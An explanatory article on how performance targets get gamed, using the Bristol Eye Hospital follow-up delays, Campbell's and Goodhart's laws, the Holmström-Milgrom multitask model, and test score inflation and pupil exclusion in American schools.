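# Gaming of performance metrics in schools, health care, safety reporting and automated essay scoring, and its lessons for AI evaluation

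## How a target can be met while performance gets worse

Governments, companies and schools judge much of their work by numbers such as hospital waiting times, examination results, accident rates and pollution readings. When money, jobs or reputations depend on a number, people have a reason to improve it in the easiest way they can, which may leave the performance it is meant to measure no better or make it worse. Writers on Soviet industry described this problem in detail in the 1950s, and economists, psychologists and public administration researchers have since documented it in schools, police forces, hospitals and government offices. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face it too, because they train and compare their systems by scores.

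### The Bristol Eye Hospital

In the early 2000s the British government set English hospitals a maximum wait for a new patient's first outpatient appointment, but no limit for follow-up appointments. Bristol Eye Hospital met the target. Its clinical director, Richard Harrad, told a House of Commons committee that it had done so "at the expense of cancellation and delay of follow-up appointments". According to BBC News' *Targets blamed for blindness* (2003), the hospital was cancelling more than 1,000 appointments a month, and some patients waited 20 months beyond the date their doctors had planned. Over two years, 25 patients, most of them with glaucoma or diabetes, lost vision because their follow-up came late. One of them, an elderly deaf woman, went completely blind while the hospital repeatedly postponed her glaucoma appointment.

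Glaucoma damages the optic nerve. Treatment can slow or stop the damage but cannot undo it, and most patients notice nothing until late in the disease, so they need regular checks for life. HSSIB, England's national patient safety investigator, looked into delays to these checks in 2020. Its *Lack of timely monitoring of patients with glaucoma* concluded that follow-up patients with glaucoma run the greatest risk of avoidable sight loss in ophthalmology, while a significant proportion of the people opticians refer with suspected glaucoma do not have it. A rule that favours new patients over existing ones therefore moves appointments away from the patients at greatest risk of avoidable sight loss.

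Harrad's evidence became public in July 2003 in *On target?*, the Public Administration Select Committee's report on the government's use of targets across public services. According to Public Finance's *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (2003), the committee complained in the report that staff were putting more creativity into getting the figures right than into improving services. The figure of 25 blinded patients came from the forms on which hospital staff record clinical incidents, and Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, think it is probably too low. Newspapers overstated the number. The committee's chairman, Tony Wright, complained in a parliamentary debate (Hansard, 2004) that within a day it had grown from tens to hundreds, and in *The Sun* to thousands.

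The headlines made the target's share of the blame seem clearer than it is. Harrad told the BBC that targets were "not in themselves a bad thing" and that the government had introduced them without extra resources. Fifteen years later, in the Royal College of Ophthalmologists' *Mike Burdon, President RCOphth strongly condemns failure to stop the continuing crisis* (2018), the college's president suggested that the argument about targets may have drawn attention away from the underlying problem, a growing gap between demand and capacity. The two explanations are compatible. There were too few appointments, so some patients had to wait, and the target led hospitals to delay those whose waits were not counted. The Department of Health replied at the time that it had always told hospitals to put clinical priorities first. It had, but a manager could ignore that instruction without any published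 figure getting worse.

### The terms

A *measure*, or metric, is a number that stands for some quality of performance, here the wait for a first appointment. A *target* is a level of a measure with rewards or penalties attached. A *proxy* is something measurable that people use in place of what they care about, as the first-appointment wait was used for timely eye care. *Gaming* means improving a measure in ways that do not improve, or that harm, what it stands for. It may be legal or fraudulent, and it requires no ill will. Nobody accused the Bristol hospital of falsifying anything, and new patients there did get their appointments sooner. A *hidden cost* is harm or lost benefit that comes from pursuing a target and that the system setting the target does not record, such as the lost sight in Bristol.

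Another example from the same parliamentary debate was the government's target for the number of farmland birds, which served as a proxy for good care of the countryside. Sir Andrew Turnbull, then head of the civil service, pointed out that the easiest way to meet it would be to breed birds in cages and release them. The bird count would be accurate, but the hedges and fields would be no better than before.

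### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Social scientists had put the general problem into words almost thirty years before the Bristol case, and had done so twice, independently.

Donald Campbell was an American social scientist who studied how to find out whether government programmes succeed. In the mid-1970s he argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will tend to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to track. He called these pessimistic laws. In Chicago, he wrote, people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote count and very few protected the census. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, whereas until shortly before then hardly anyone had used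 the census to decide anything.

Campbell's law holds that using a measure to make decisions tends to corrupt both the measure and the work it is meant to monitor. Campbell gave an example from policing. Some American police departments were under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they had solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, including, in the opinion of a sociologist who studied the practice, some he had not committed. The clearance rate rose but became a poor measure of how many crimes the police had solved. A worse effect was that courts gave shorter sentences to the men who admitted to the most crimes.

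Charles Goodhart came to the problem from monetary economics. At the Bank of England around 1970, he helped estimate how much money British households and firms would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, which suggested that the Bank could control the quantity of money through interest rates alone. The Bank used this as one argument for abolishing direct limits on bank lending. The authorities adopted the new approach in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Banks that were now free to compete bid so hard for deposits that a well-placed customer could arguably profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money in another. The quantity of money rose far above what incomes and interest rates implied, and the relationship broke down within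 a couple of years of being estimated.

At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart summed this up as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In a recollection reprinted in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018), he says he meant it as a humorous throwaway line. He had noticed that the economic relationships governments had chosen as targets seemed to break down worst, although the oil shock and inflation of 1973 and 1974 might have loosened many relationships. He also quotes a remark attributed to Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada: "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

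*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) argues that the law concerns real regularities, not coincidences in data. These regularities depend heavily on the institutions in force when statisticians collected the data. If the institutions change, for instance because policymakers start to use the regularity to set policy, the regularity loses its basis. This can happen without anyone cheating. The banks in 1972, for example, were doing what the new rules allowed and encouraged.

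Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, distinguishes the two laws by saying that Campbell saw participants exploiting a metric, while Goodhart saw an inference about a system fail because its rules had changed. Bristol fits both. Before the target, a short wait for a first appointment may well have been a fair sign that a clinic was coping with its patients. Afterwards, a clinic could have a short first wait because it was not coping, so the inference failed, as Goodhart described. The care itself also got worse, which is Campbell's point. Keith Hoskin later paraphrased the idea as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure", which is stronger than either original, since Goodhart wrote only that regularities "tend to" collapse and Campbell's law describes a matter of degree.

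Manheim adds that a metric can fail even when nobody changes their behavior in response to it. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but among the very tallest people the best player is unlikely to be the tallest, partly because very tall people tend to be less well coordinated. Strong rewards push people toward the top of the range, where a proxy that works across the ordinary range becomes weaker.

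### What an outsider can tell from a met target

Gwyn Bevan, of the London School of Economics, and Christopher Hood, of Oxford, used these ideas to examine the regime under which the Bristol hospital worked. From 2001 the Department of Health gave each health care organisation in England a yearly star rating, a single score that summarised about 50 targets. Managers of badly rated organisations faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal. Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror" and half-jokingly compare it with Soviet planning.

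Bevan and Hood argue that managing by targets relies on synecdoche, in which a part stands for the whole. A government sets targets for some priority area of work and leaves the rest aside. Within that area, a few things have good indicators, which can be read like dials. Many more have poor indicators, which Bevan and Hood, borrowing an image, compare to tin openers because they open up questions without answering them. Some things have no usable data at all, and in health care this has largely been true of the quality of treatment. A government that manages by targets therefore assumes that the unmeasured work does not matter and that its indicators are good enough for the rest. Bevan and Hood think this is a large assumption even if everyone behaves honestly. Gaming makes it much larger, because unmeasured work is the obvious place to take time and money from.

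Suppose now that a hospital reports that it has met its targets. Unless those at the centre know what sort of people run the hospital, they cannot tell which of four things has happened:

1. All is well. The hospital performs as the centre would wish, in measured and unmeasured work alike.
2. The hospital does well in the areas that the targets cover, but at the price of unacceptably poor performance where nobody measures.
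3. The measured figures look fine, but what the staff are doing runs against the purpose of the targets. Bevan and Hood use the phrase "hitting the target and missing the point".
4. The hospital missed its targets and has hidden the fact by manipulating data, either by exploiting a vague definition or by making figures up.

All four produce the same entry in a published table. Bristol's success on the target for new patients looked like anyone else's, and the difference became known because a doctor told a committee about it. Bevan and Hood found this was typical. Nobody in England was systematically checking the data behind the ratings, so evidence of gaming emerged by chance, through anecdotes or inquiries into something else.

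The eye clinics also show how long hospitals can go without knowing the extent of such harm. In 2009 a national safety agency counted 44 reports of concern about delayed glaucoma appointments, including 13 patients who had gone blind over four years. A 2017 survey by the Royal College of Ophthalmologists estimated that up to 22 people a month across the United Kingdom were permanently losing sight because of delayed and cancelled appointments. The college wrote in *BOSU report shows patients losing sight to follow-up appointment delays* that hospitals had no routine data on delayed follow-ups and so could not quantify the harm. In 2020 HSSIB found that a newer target, 18 weeks from referral to treatment, was again leading hospitals to put new patients ahead of existing ones. Hospitals also earned less for a follow-up appointment than for a first one. By then the health service had asked eye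 clinics to submit figures on their follow-ups, but few were doing so.

In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked how many people in England were waiting for a glaucoma follow-up, and for how long. The minister replied that the Department of Health did not hold the data, but that 602,163 patients were on the official eye-care waiting list, 69.8% of them for under 18 weeks (Parallel Parliament, *Glaucoma*, 2026). That list leaves out appointments after a patient's first treatment. Across health care as a whole, more patients may be waiting for follow-ups than to begin treatment. Marshall, in *Scale of ophthalmology follow-up backlogs and need for better data collection*, relays a think tank's estimate of 11 million patients in England waiting for follow-ups, while the news reported in July 2023 that 7.47 million were waiting to begin treatment.

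By contrast, the Welsh Government's *Eye care measures for NHS outpatients* (2026) counts new and follow-up patients together if a missed date would put them at risk of irreversible harm, and compares each patient's wait with their own target date. In January 2026, only 51.1% were waiting within their target date or up to 25% beyond it. That is an uncomfortable figure for a government to publish, but it includes patients like those who lost their sight in Bristol, whom the English figure leaves out.

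### Ratchets, thresholds and distorted output

Bevan and Hood take from the history of Soviet planning three forms of gaming.

A *ratchet effect* arises when planners base next year's target on this year's result. A manager who far exceeds the target just gets a harder one next year, so he holds back. Bevan and Hood quote a saying from Soviet industry that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105 per cent but never by 125. Good work that people could have done is lost, and the figures don't show it.

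A *threshold effect* occurs when results cluster just above a pass mark or just within a time limit. Those who miss the target have a reason to improve, but those who comfortably beat it can let their performance slip towards it without penalty. An organisation with outstanding results and a few failures may then rank below one that is mediocre throughout. Ambulance and emergency waiting times in England later showed this effect clearly.

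*Output distortion* means meeting a target while sacrificing important things the target doesn't measure. Soviet factories were notorious for it. A nail factory made the biggest nails it could when planners set its target by weight, and the smallest when they set it by number. Bristol's cancelled follow-ups are another example.

Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Planners can reduce crowding at a common threshold by giving each organisation its own target based on its past performance, but this strengthens the ratchet effect. Setting a single target for everyone avoids the ratchet effect but brings back the crowding. Neither approach prevents output distortion, which comes from what the target omits.

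The amount of gaming depends on the people working under a target as well as on the rules. Bevan and Hood sort managers and professionals into "saints", who report their own failings unprompted; "honest triers", who don't advertise their failings but don't manipulate the data either; "reactive gamers", who share the system's goals but will game it given reason and opportunity; and "rational maniacs", who don't share the goals and manipulate data to hide what they do. Targets work tolerably well if most people belong to the first two groups and stay there, but honest triers may start gaming when they see gamers rewarded with high star ratings and bigger budgets. Bevan and Hood liken this to Gresham's law, by which bad money drives out good. They could not say how many English managers were of each type, because nobody had collected the evidence, but they judged that gaming was spreading under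 the star ratings.

### The multitask model

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why rewarding one good thing can take away from another, using a model that Bevan and Hood call a classic. Earlier theory had treated pay for results mainly as a trade-off between effort and risk. A stronger reward makes people work harder, but it also exposes them to bad luck, for which the employer has to compensate them. Holmström and Milgrom extended the theory to workers who have more than one task.

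Take two tasks, with effort e₁ on the task that the employer can measure and e₂ on the one that it cannot. The employer observes x, which equals e₁ plus some random noise, and pays

pay = s + b·x

where s is a fixed salary and b is the strength of the reward. Effort costs the worker C(e₁, e₂) in time and fatigue. Holmström and Milgrom allow for the fact that people do not hate all work: up to a point the worker will put in effort for the salary alone. If r stands for the worker's dislike of risk and σ² for the variance of the noise, the worker chooses the two efforts to make the following as large as possible:

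s + b·e₁ − C(e₁, e₂) − ½·r·σ²·b²

The worker therefore adds effort to each task until the last unit costs as much as it earns. If C₁ and C₂ are the costs of one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, then C₁ = b and C₂ = 0, because the unmeasured task earns nothing extra.

Now let the employer raise b. Effort on the measured task goes up, and effort on the other task moves with it according to

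change in e₂ = −(C₁₂ / C₂₂) × change in e₁

C₂₂ is positive and measures how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more tiring as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ measures how much harder that task becomes when the worker does more of the measured one. If both tasks draw on the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and a stronger reward for the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured one. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward increases effort on both, so the model is not an argument against rewards in general.

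What should the employer do? Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the employer of one more unit of each kind of effort. The best strength of reward is

b = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The denominator reflects the old consideration that noise and fear of risk call for a weaker reward. The new consideration is in the numerator, which is the value of an extra unit of measured effort minus the value of the unmeasured effort it displaces. If the two values are equal, the best reward, b, is zero. If the displaced effort is worth more, b is negative, and the employer would do better to discourage the measured task.

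In the extreme case, the worker cares only about total hours, not how they are divided between tasks. Any reward for the measured task, however small, then leads the worker to put all their effort into it. On a flat salary, the worker has no reason to prefer either task and may as well divide the time as the employer asks. So if the work is worthless without some of the unmeasured part, the best contract is a flat salary with no reward for results. Holmström and Milgrom showed that this holds even for a worker who does not mind risk, a result the older theory could not have produced. Bevan and Hood conclude that a government cannot prevent serious distortion by choosing its indicators cleverly, whether it uses a few good ones or many poor ones.

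An eye clinic comes close to the extreme case, because an hour spent with a new patient cannot be spent with a follow-up patient. Doctors in Bristol still saw some follow-up patients, which suggests that their sense of duty partly counteracted the reward. The model allows for this only by assuming that people will do some work unpaid. It predicts the direction of the shift, but only evidence from real hospitals can show how large the shift is.

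A measure can rise while the value of the work falls. Suppose a clinic divides 10 units of effort between measured and unmeasured work, and the value of its work is the square root of measured effort times unmeasured effort, so that each kind is useless without the other. An even split gives a value of √(5 × 5) = 5. The table shows how the value changes as a target shifts effort from unmeasured to measured work.

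| Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Change in the measure | Value | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | none | 5.0 | none |
| 6 | 4 | +20% | 4.9 | −2% |
| 7 | 3 | +40% | 4.6 | −8% |
| 8 | 2 | +60% | 4.0 | −20% |
| 9 | 1 | +80% | 3.0 | −40% |
| 10 | 0 | +100% | 0 | −100% |

At 9 and 1, the clinic can report an improvement of 80%, although its work is worth 40% less than before. Moving the first unit raises the measure by 20% and lowers the value of the work by only 2%, so a manager who looked hard for damage early on might find almost none. Each further unit raises the measure by the same amount but lowers the value by more than the one before.

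People often work harder under targets, so total effort may rise above 10 units. But if nine tenths of that effort goes to the measured task, the value is three tenths of the total effort, and the clinic would need nearly 17 units to get back to the value it originally produced with 10.

The better defence is that the clinic may not have started from an even split. If it had been neglecting new patients, spending 2 units on them and 8 on follow-ups, its work would have been worth 4. A target that moved it to 5 and 5 would raise the measure by 150% and the value by 25%, and would rightly be called a success. If the same target then pushed the split to 9 and 1, the value would fall to 3, below where it began. Because the measure rises all the way from 2 to 9, no one could tell from it when the target stopped doing good.

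## Teaching to the test and inflated scores

School results are easier to check than a clinic's waiting times, because researchers can give pupils a second test of the same subject, without consequences, and see whether they do as well. Researchers have done this in the United States since about 1990, after many states and districts turned tests that had only monitored pupils into *high-stakes tests*, whose results have consequences for pupils, teachers or schools.

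### What a test score can show

A test covers only a sample of its subject. Suppose nine-year-olds should be able to spell 2,000 words. If a teacher picks 20 of them at random and a pupil spells 15 correctly, the teacher can reasonably infer that the pupil can spell about 1,500 of the 2,000. But if the pupil had seen the list the night before, a perfect score would show only that the pupil can spell those 20 words. Specialists call the quality a score is meant to measure, here the ability to spell, the *construct*. A score is good evidence of the construct only if the pupil would do about as well on a different sample.

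A school that needs higher scores can teach more, through longer lessons or extra help for struggling pupils. Its pupils then know more of the subject and would do better on any fair test of it.

Teachers can also shift time toward what is tested, as the multitask model predicts. If the state tests mathematics but not history, they can take an hour from history. The mathematics score still means what it did before, but pupils learn less history. Teachers can also shift time within mathematics, from topics that rarely come up to topics that come up every year. The score then overstates how much pupils have improved in the subject as a whole.

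Teachers can also coach pupils on the form of the questions. If the test always asks for the area of a shape drawn on a grid, pupils can learn to count squares and still not know how to find the area when a question gives only the lengths of the sides.

*Score inflation* is a rise in test scores larger than the rise in what pupils know. It comes from coaching and from concentrating on the topics that appear most often on a particular test, not from extra teaching.

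### Detecting inflation with a second test

An *audit test* checks another test by measuring the same quality with no reward attached. Two tests rarely share a scale, so researchers compare gains by dividing each one by the standard deviation, which measures how widely pupils' scores spread around the average. The following example is invented.

| Test | Average before | Average after | Standard deviation | Gain in standard deviations |
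|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded test | 60 | 66 | 15 | 0.40 |
| Audit test | 240 | 243 | 30 | 0.10 |

The median pupil now scores at about the 66th percentile of the old distribution on the rewarded test, but at about the 54th on the audit test. If the audit test is a fair check, three quarters of the reported gain is inflation.

The audit test may be unfair to a state that has improved its teaching of things the test barely covers. Pupils may also not try hard on a test that doesn't count, but if their effort was equally low in both years, this lowers both audit scores and doesn't affect the gain. An audit test can also be too lenient if it closely resembles the rewarded test, because coaching for one will raise scores on both.

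### An old test given again

In the 1980s almost every American state reported that its pupils were above the national average. To find out whether such results could be trusted, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a large, poor urban district. The district had used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986, called Test C in the paper, and then switched to a similar one, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 third-grade pupils in 36 schools.

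The mathematics results for the median school are in grade equivalents, which express a score in years and months of schooling. The district tested in spring, when an average American third-grader would score 3.7.

| Year | Test | Status | Grade equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C | in official use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B | newly introduced | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B | in official use | 4.3 |
| 1990 | C | no longer in use | 3.8 (3.7 on newer national norms) |

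The published figures suggested a setback when the test changed and then a strong recovery. But on the old test, pupils were about four months behind those of 1986. The simplest explanation is that pupils were close to average throughout and scored half a year higher on whichever test their teachers had got used to.

Lack of effort on a test that didn't count can't explain much of the six-month gap. To check for this, Koretz and colleagues gave some pupils a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official one. It carried no consequences either, yet the scores were within a month of the official results, though a little extra practice may have masked some lack of effort. The similar scores also make it unlikely that pupils had memorised particular questions. They seem to have learned the style and content of Test B.

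In a third comparison, about 700 pupils took a new mathematics test that covered the same curriculum as Test B but included open-ended questions. Such questions are harder, so the researchers first used pupils in two other districts to make scores on the two tests comparable. Even so, the pupils scored seven months lower than on Test B.

The evidence on reading was mixed. Pupils scored four months lower on the old test in 1990 than in 1986, but the median pupil in 1990 did about as well on the old test as on the new one. The district's official reading scores had barely risen since 1987, so there was little recent gain that could have been inflated.

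*Source of Lake Wobegon*, an article critical of this research, calls the evidence for inflation "less than abundant" and objects that the 1991 study used an unidentified district and unidentified tests. Outsiders cannot check the study against the district's records, but the researchers could not have done it without anonymity. Many districts refused to take part, and one withdrew weeks before the testing because it feared the political consequences of being identified. A single district also cannot show how common inflation is, so researchers needed a test that pupils took in many states.

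### State gains against the national test

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a federal programme that tests samples of pupils across the country. Schools and teachers gain nothing from a good result. Each pupil answers only part of a large pool of questions, so the programme can cover much more of a subject than one pupil could get through in a sitting, and teachers would find it hard to coach pupils for the test.

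Kentucky, an early case, paid schools for improvement on its own test. White (1997), in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, reported gains in every tested subject in elementary, middle and high schools. In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron examined whether such gains reflected real learning and found score inflation. A report for the state's legislators expressed discomfort with "giving schools rewards and sanctions" without changes to the system, according to Education Week (1998).

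Some of Kentucky's progress was real, though. Its fourth-graders improved on the NAEP reading test between 1994 and 1998, but some people wondered whether scores had risen only because the state excluded more pupils with disabilities. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that a federally funded researcher looked at how pupils similar to the excluded ones had done on the state's own test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

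*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the rising state test scores known as the "Texas miracle" with the state's results on NAEP. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by between 0.31 and 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, about as much as in the nation as a whole. The exception was fourth-grade mathematics, in which Texas gained between 0.25 and 0.43 standard deviations on NAEP from 1992 to 1996, far more than the nation. Even in that subject, its gains on the state test were much larger.

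Klein and colleagues could not establish why results on the two tests diverged, but they thought narrow test preparation was a plausible reason. Texas published its questions after each year's test, and the next year's questions were very similar. The researchers also noted that NAEP might cover different material, although they questioned how different "reading" and "math" could be in Texas from elsewhere.

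### Which skills improved in Chicago

Comparing total scores can show that a gain is inflated but may not show what produced it. Looking at individual questions can help explain the gain, as the economist Brian Jacob did for Chicago. Starting in 1996–97, the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. It also made pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade repeat the year if they still fell below a minimum standard in reading or mathematics after summer school. Both rules used the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a commercial multiple-choice test.

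Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, found that by 2000 Chicago's scores were about 0.30 standard deviations higher in mathematics, and 0.20 higher in reading, than earlier trends and changes in the pupil population would predict. Other large Midwestern cities had no such rise. Chicago's pupils made no comparable gain on the Illinois state test, which was not part of the new rules. The version published in 2005 limits this last finding to younger pupils.

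The Illinois test was an imperfect audit. Until the mid-1990s, newspapers ranked schools by their scores on it, and schools treated it as the important test. If schools then shifted their preparation to the Iowa test, the state scores would have lost some of their earlier inflation, and that loss would have hidden part of any real improvement.

Chicago used the same form of the Iowa test in 1994, 1996 and 1998, so Jacob could compare answers to identical questions before and after the new rules. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on computation and basic number concepts, which made up much of the test and are easy to drill. It rose by only 1.7 points on estimation, interpreting data and solving word problems.

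In reading, the gains varied with a question's position in the test but not with its type. Correct answers rose by 3.6 points in the first fifth of the test and by 6.7 in the last fifth, apparently because pupils had stopped giving up towards the end. Even on generous assumptions, guessing explains only 10 to 15% of the overall gains. Cheating by teachers increased, but it explains only a very small part. A pupil who concentrates to the last page scores higher without reading any better, although one could argue that the earlier scores were the misleading ones, because they understated what pupils could do when they tried.

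Teachers can focus on the topics a test emphasises only if they can predict them. Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era*, analysed individual questions from the mathematics and reading tests of three states. In each state, a few curriculum standards accounted for a large share of the marks, while others were never tested. Pupils did better on the standards that had carried more weight in earlier years. Teachers might have stressed some of those standards anyway, so the pattern doesn't prove that they were teaching to the test, but it does show that doing so would have raised scores.

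### Lost lessons and misleading reports

Pupils lost lessons in subjects that weren't tested. Koretz and Barron's survey found that elementary teachers in Kentucky moved time between mathematics and science depending on which one the state tested in their grade. In Chicago, scores in science and social studies, which didn't count, went up after 1996, but the gains in mathematics and reading were two to four times as large. The weakest pupils gained least in science and social studies, which suggests to Jacob that schools were shifting effort away from those subjects for these pupils in particular.

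Inflated scores also misinform the people who rely on them. In the district that Koretz and colleagues studied, the median pupil who took both tests in 1990 ranked at the 67th percentile nationally on the official mathematics test and at the 51st on the old one. That pupil's parents would have thought their child was ahead of about two-thirds of Americans of the same age, when the child was about average, and would have had less reason to ask for help.

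State test results in Texas may have misled parents about which schools were strong. Klein and colleagues gave three other tests, one in mathematics and two in science, to about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 schools a few weeks after the state test. Schools' average scores on these three tests were closely correlated, at between 0.71 and 0.88 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none), but their correlations with the schools' averages on the state mathematics test were between −0.07 and 0.03. Individual pupils who did well on the state test tended to do well on the others, but a parent who used the state results to choose between these schools would have done about as well choosing at random. The 20 schools were all in one part of Texas and did not represent the state, and Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalise from them.

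The statewide results misled policymakers about inequality. By 1998 the gap between black and white pupils on the state test had shrunk to about half the gap on NAEP. The NAEP gap had widened slightly since 1994. Part of the narrowing on the state test may have occurred because the test was so easy that the best pupils had no room left to improve. Klein and colleagues also thought it plausible that schools with many poor and minority pupils were doing the most test preparation, which would mean that these pupils, whose progress the state was celebrating, were getting the narrowest lessons.

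### Gains that held up on the audit test

Rewarding test scores may still improve learning. The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in January 2002, made every state test pupils yearly in reading and mathematics from third to eighth grade and threatened penalties for schools that fell behind. Some states already had similar rules, so the act changed less for them. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Dee and Jacob (2010) compared these states with the rest. They measured how far each group's NAEP scores after 2002 departed from their earlier trend, and took the difference between the two departures as the effect of the law. A recession or a new fashion in teaching that affected all states alike would cancel out.

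By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 0.22 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. Both weak and strong pupils gained. Eighth-grade mathematics scores rose less, and mainly among low achievers. Fourth-grade reading scores did not consistently improve.

Coaching for state tests is unlikely to explain these scores, since they come from NAEP. Results from TIMSS, an international mathematics test, support the same conclusion. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) reports that American fourth-graders gained 11 points on TIMSS between 2003 and 2007, while those in other rich countries gained 4. NAEP may still overstate gains somewhat. Education Next's *Revelations from the TIMSS* puts the long-run American gains on NAEP at two to three times those on TIMSS and on PISA,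 another international test.

Districts also spent nearly $600 more per pupil because of the law, and some of the improvement may have come from the spending rather than the pressure. Teachers moved time from science and social studies to the tested subjects, especially reading. Dee and Jacob found no gain in reading, so much of that time appears to have produced no improvement detectable on NAEP. Jacob had suggested a reason in his Chicago study: children learn mathematics mostly at school, whereas their reading depends a good deal on their families and other influences outside school.

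### State and national trends since 2009

State tests have continued to show more progress than NAEP. The fullest comparison, *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), matched 628 changes in state scores between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic years, with the NAEP changes for the same state, grade, subject and two-year period. On average, state tests showed about 0.05 standard deviations more improvement every two years. Earlier studies had put the difference at 0.08, for 26 states in 2003–2005 and for four states in the 1990s. Since 2015 the two have moved in opposite directions, with state scores rising by an average of 0.041 every two years and NAEP scores falling by 0.008.

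reardon and colleagues do not claim that all of this is inflation. State tests follow the state's curriculum more closely than NAEP does, and pupils may really be improving at what their state has chosen to teach. Nor does the figure include anything that states gained by making their tests easier. A state can raise its pass rate by lowering the pass mark, without any change in the classroom, and the researchers excluded every period in which a state altered its test or its marks. They had to exclude a lot. Between one round of NAEP and the next, results stayed comparable in only 64% of cases, and between 2013 and 2015, when many states adopted new tests, in only 17%. In the remaining cases the state's own results cannot show whether its pupils improved.

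The study also shows a problem with relying on NAEP alone. NAEP tests only a sample of each state's pupils, so roughly half of the variation between states in its two-year changes is noise. This makes a single state's two-year change unreliable, although an average over hundreds of comparisons is still reliable.

State tests, which nearly every pupil takes, are biased but precise, and the bias can be estimated. With the figures for the years since 2015, the best guess at a state's true NAEP change from its own test is roughly

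estimated NAEP change = −0.008 + 0.22 × (state test change − 0.041)

A state that reports a gain of 0.10 standard deviations on its own test should therefore expect a gain of only about 0.005 on NAEP. The researchers estimate that such predictions have a typical error of 0.025, compared with 0.046 for the state's own NAEP result. Using both tests together reduces the typical error to 0.022.

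## Removing pupils and patients from the count

Some people suspected that Kentucky had raised its reading scores by testing fewer pupils with disabilities. They were probably wrong, but the suspicion was reasonable, because leaving out low scorers raises the average even if no pupil reads better.

Suppose a school has 100 pupils. Ninety of them average 70 marks on a test and the other ten average 30, so the school's average is

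(90 × 70 + 10 × 30) / 100 = 66

If the ten stay away, the average rises to 70, although nobody has learned more. To reach 70 with everyone present, the school would have to teach its pupils enough to raise their total by 400 marks, which is four for every pupil or 40 for each of the ten. In general, excluding a share p of the pupils raises the average by p times the gap between the average marks of those who stay and those who go, here 0.1 × 40 = 4. The school therefore gains more from excluding pupils who are further behind. An audit test reveals the inflated average only if the excluded pupils also take it.

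Some exclusions are fair. If a child arrived last month speaking only Spanish, a mathematics test in English shows little of what the child can do, and counting the score in full would penalise the school for admitting them. But schools can also use any such exemption to keep weak pupils out of the results.

### Exempting and suspending weak pupils

In 1996–97 Florida began to judge schools by a new state test, leaving out the results of pupils in most disability categories. Schools have little discretion over some of these categories, such as deafness, but more over whether a struggling child has a learning disability. Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, followed pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade in six large counties to see whether more of them moved into the exempt categories. The table gives the share of pupils in those categories.

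| Pupils | 1991–92 | 1995–96 (last year before the test) | 1998–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7.3% | 8.8% | 10.8% |
| Eligible for free lunches | 8.7% | 10.6% | 13.2% |
| Not eligible | 6.1% | 6.2% | 7.4% |

The share of poor pupils with an exempting disability was already rising before the test arrived, so the later rise proves little by itself. The grade in which schools reclassified pupils is better evidence. Results first counted in fourth grade. Among poor third-graders without an exempting disability, the share classified as having one by fourth grade rose from 3.3% before the new test to 3.8% after it. For better-off pupils it stayed at 1.9%. The rates for the moves into second, third and fifth grade did not change significantly for either group.

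Figlio and Getzler estimated a much larger effect with a statistical model that compares each pupil's classification before and after the test. After allowing for a general upward trend, they attributed to the test a rise of about 1 percentage point among better-off pupils and 5 points among poor ones. The estimate for poor pupils is hard to reconcile with the table, where the share among them rose by 2.6 points in three years, so the jump at fourth grade is probably a safer guide to the size of the effect. The model also shows that schools were more likely to reclassify pupils who had scored low the year before, and that schools with many poor pupils did so most.

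A pupil in special education cost on average 1.9 times as much as one in ordinary classes, and many states limited how many pupils a special education teacher could take. Reclassifying a child to protect a rating could therefore use up money and a place that another child needed. Figlio and Getzler acknowledge that some of the reclassified children may have been better off, if schools had previously been placing too few children in special education.

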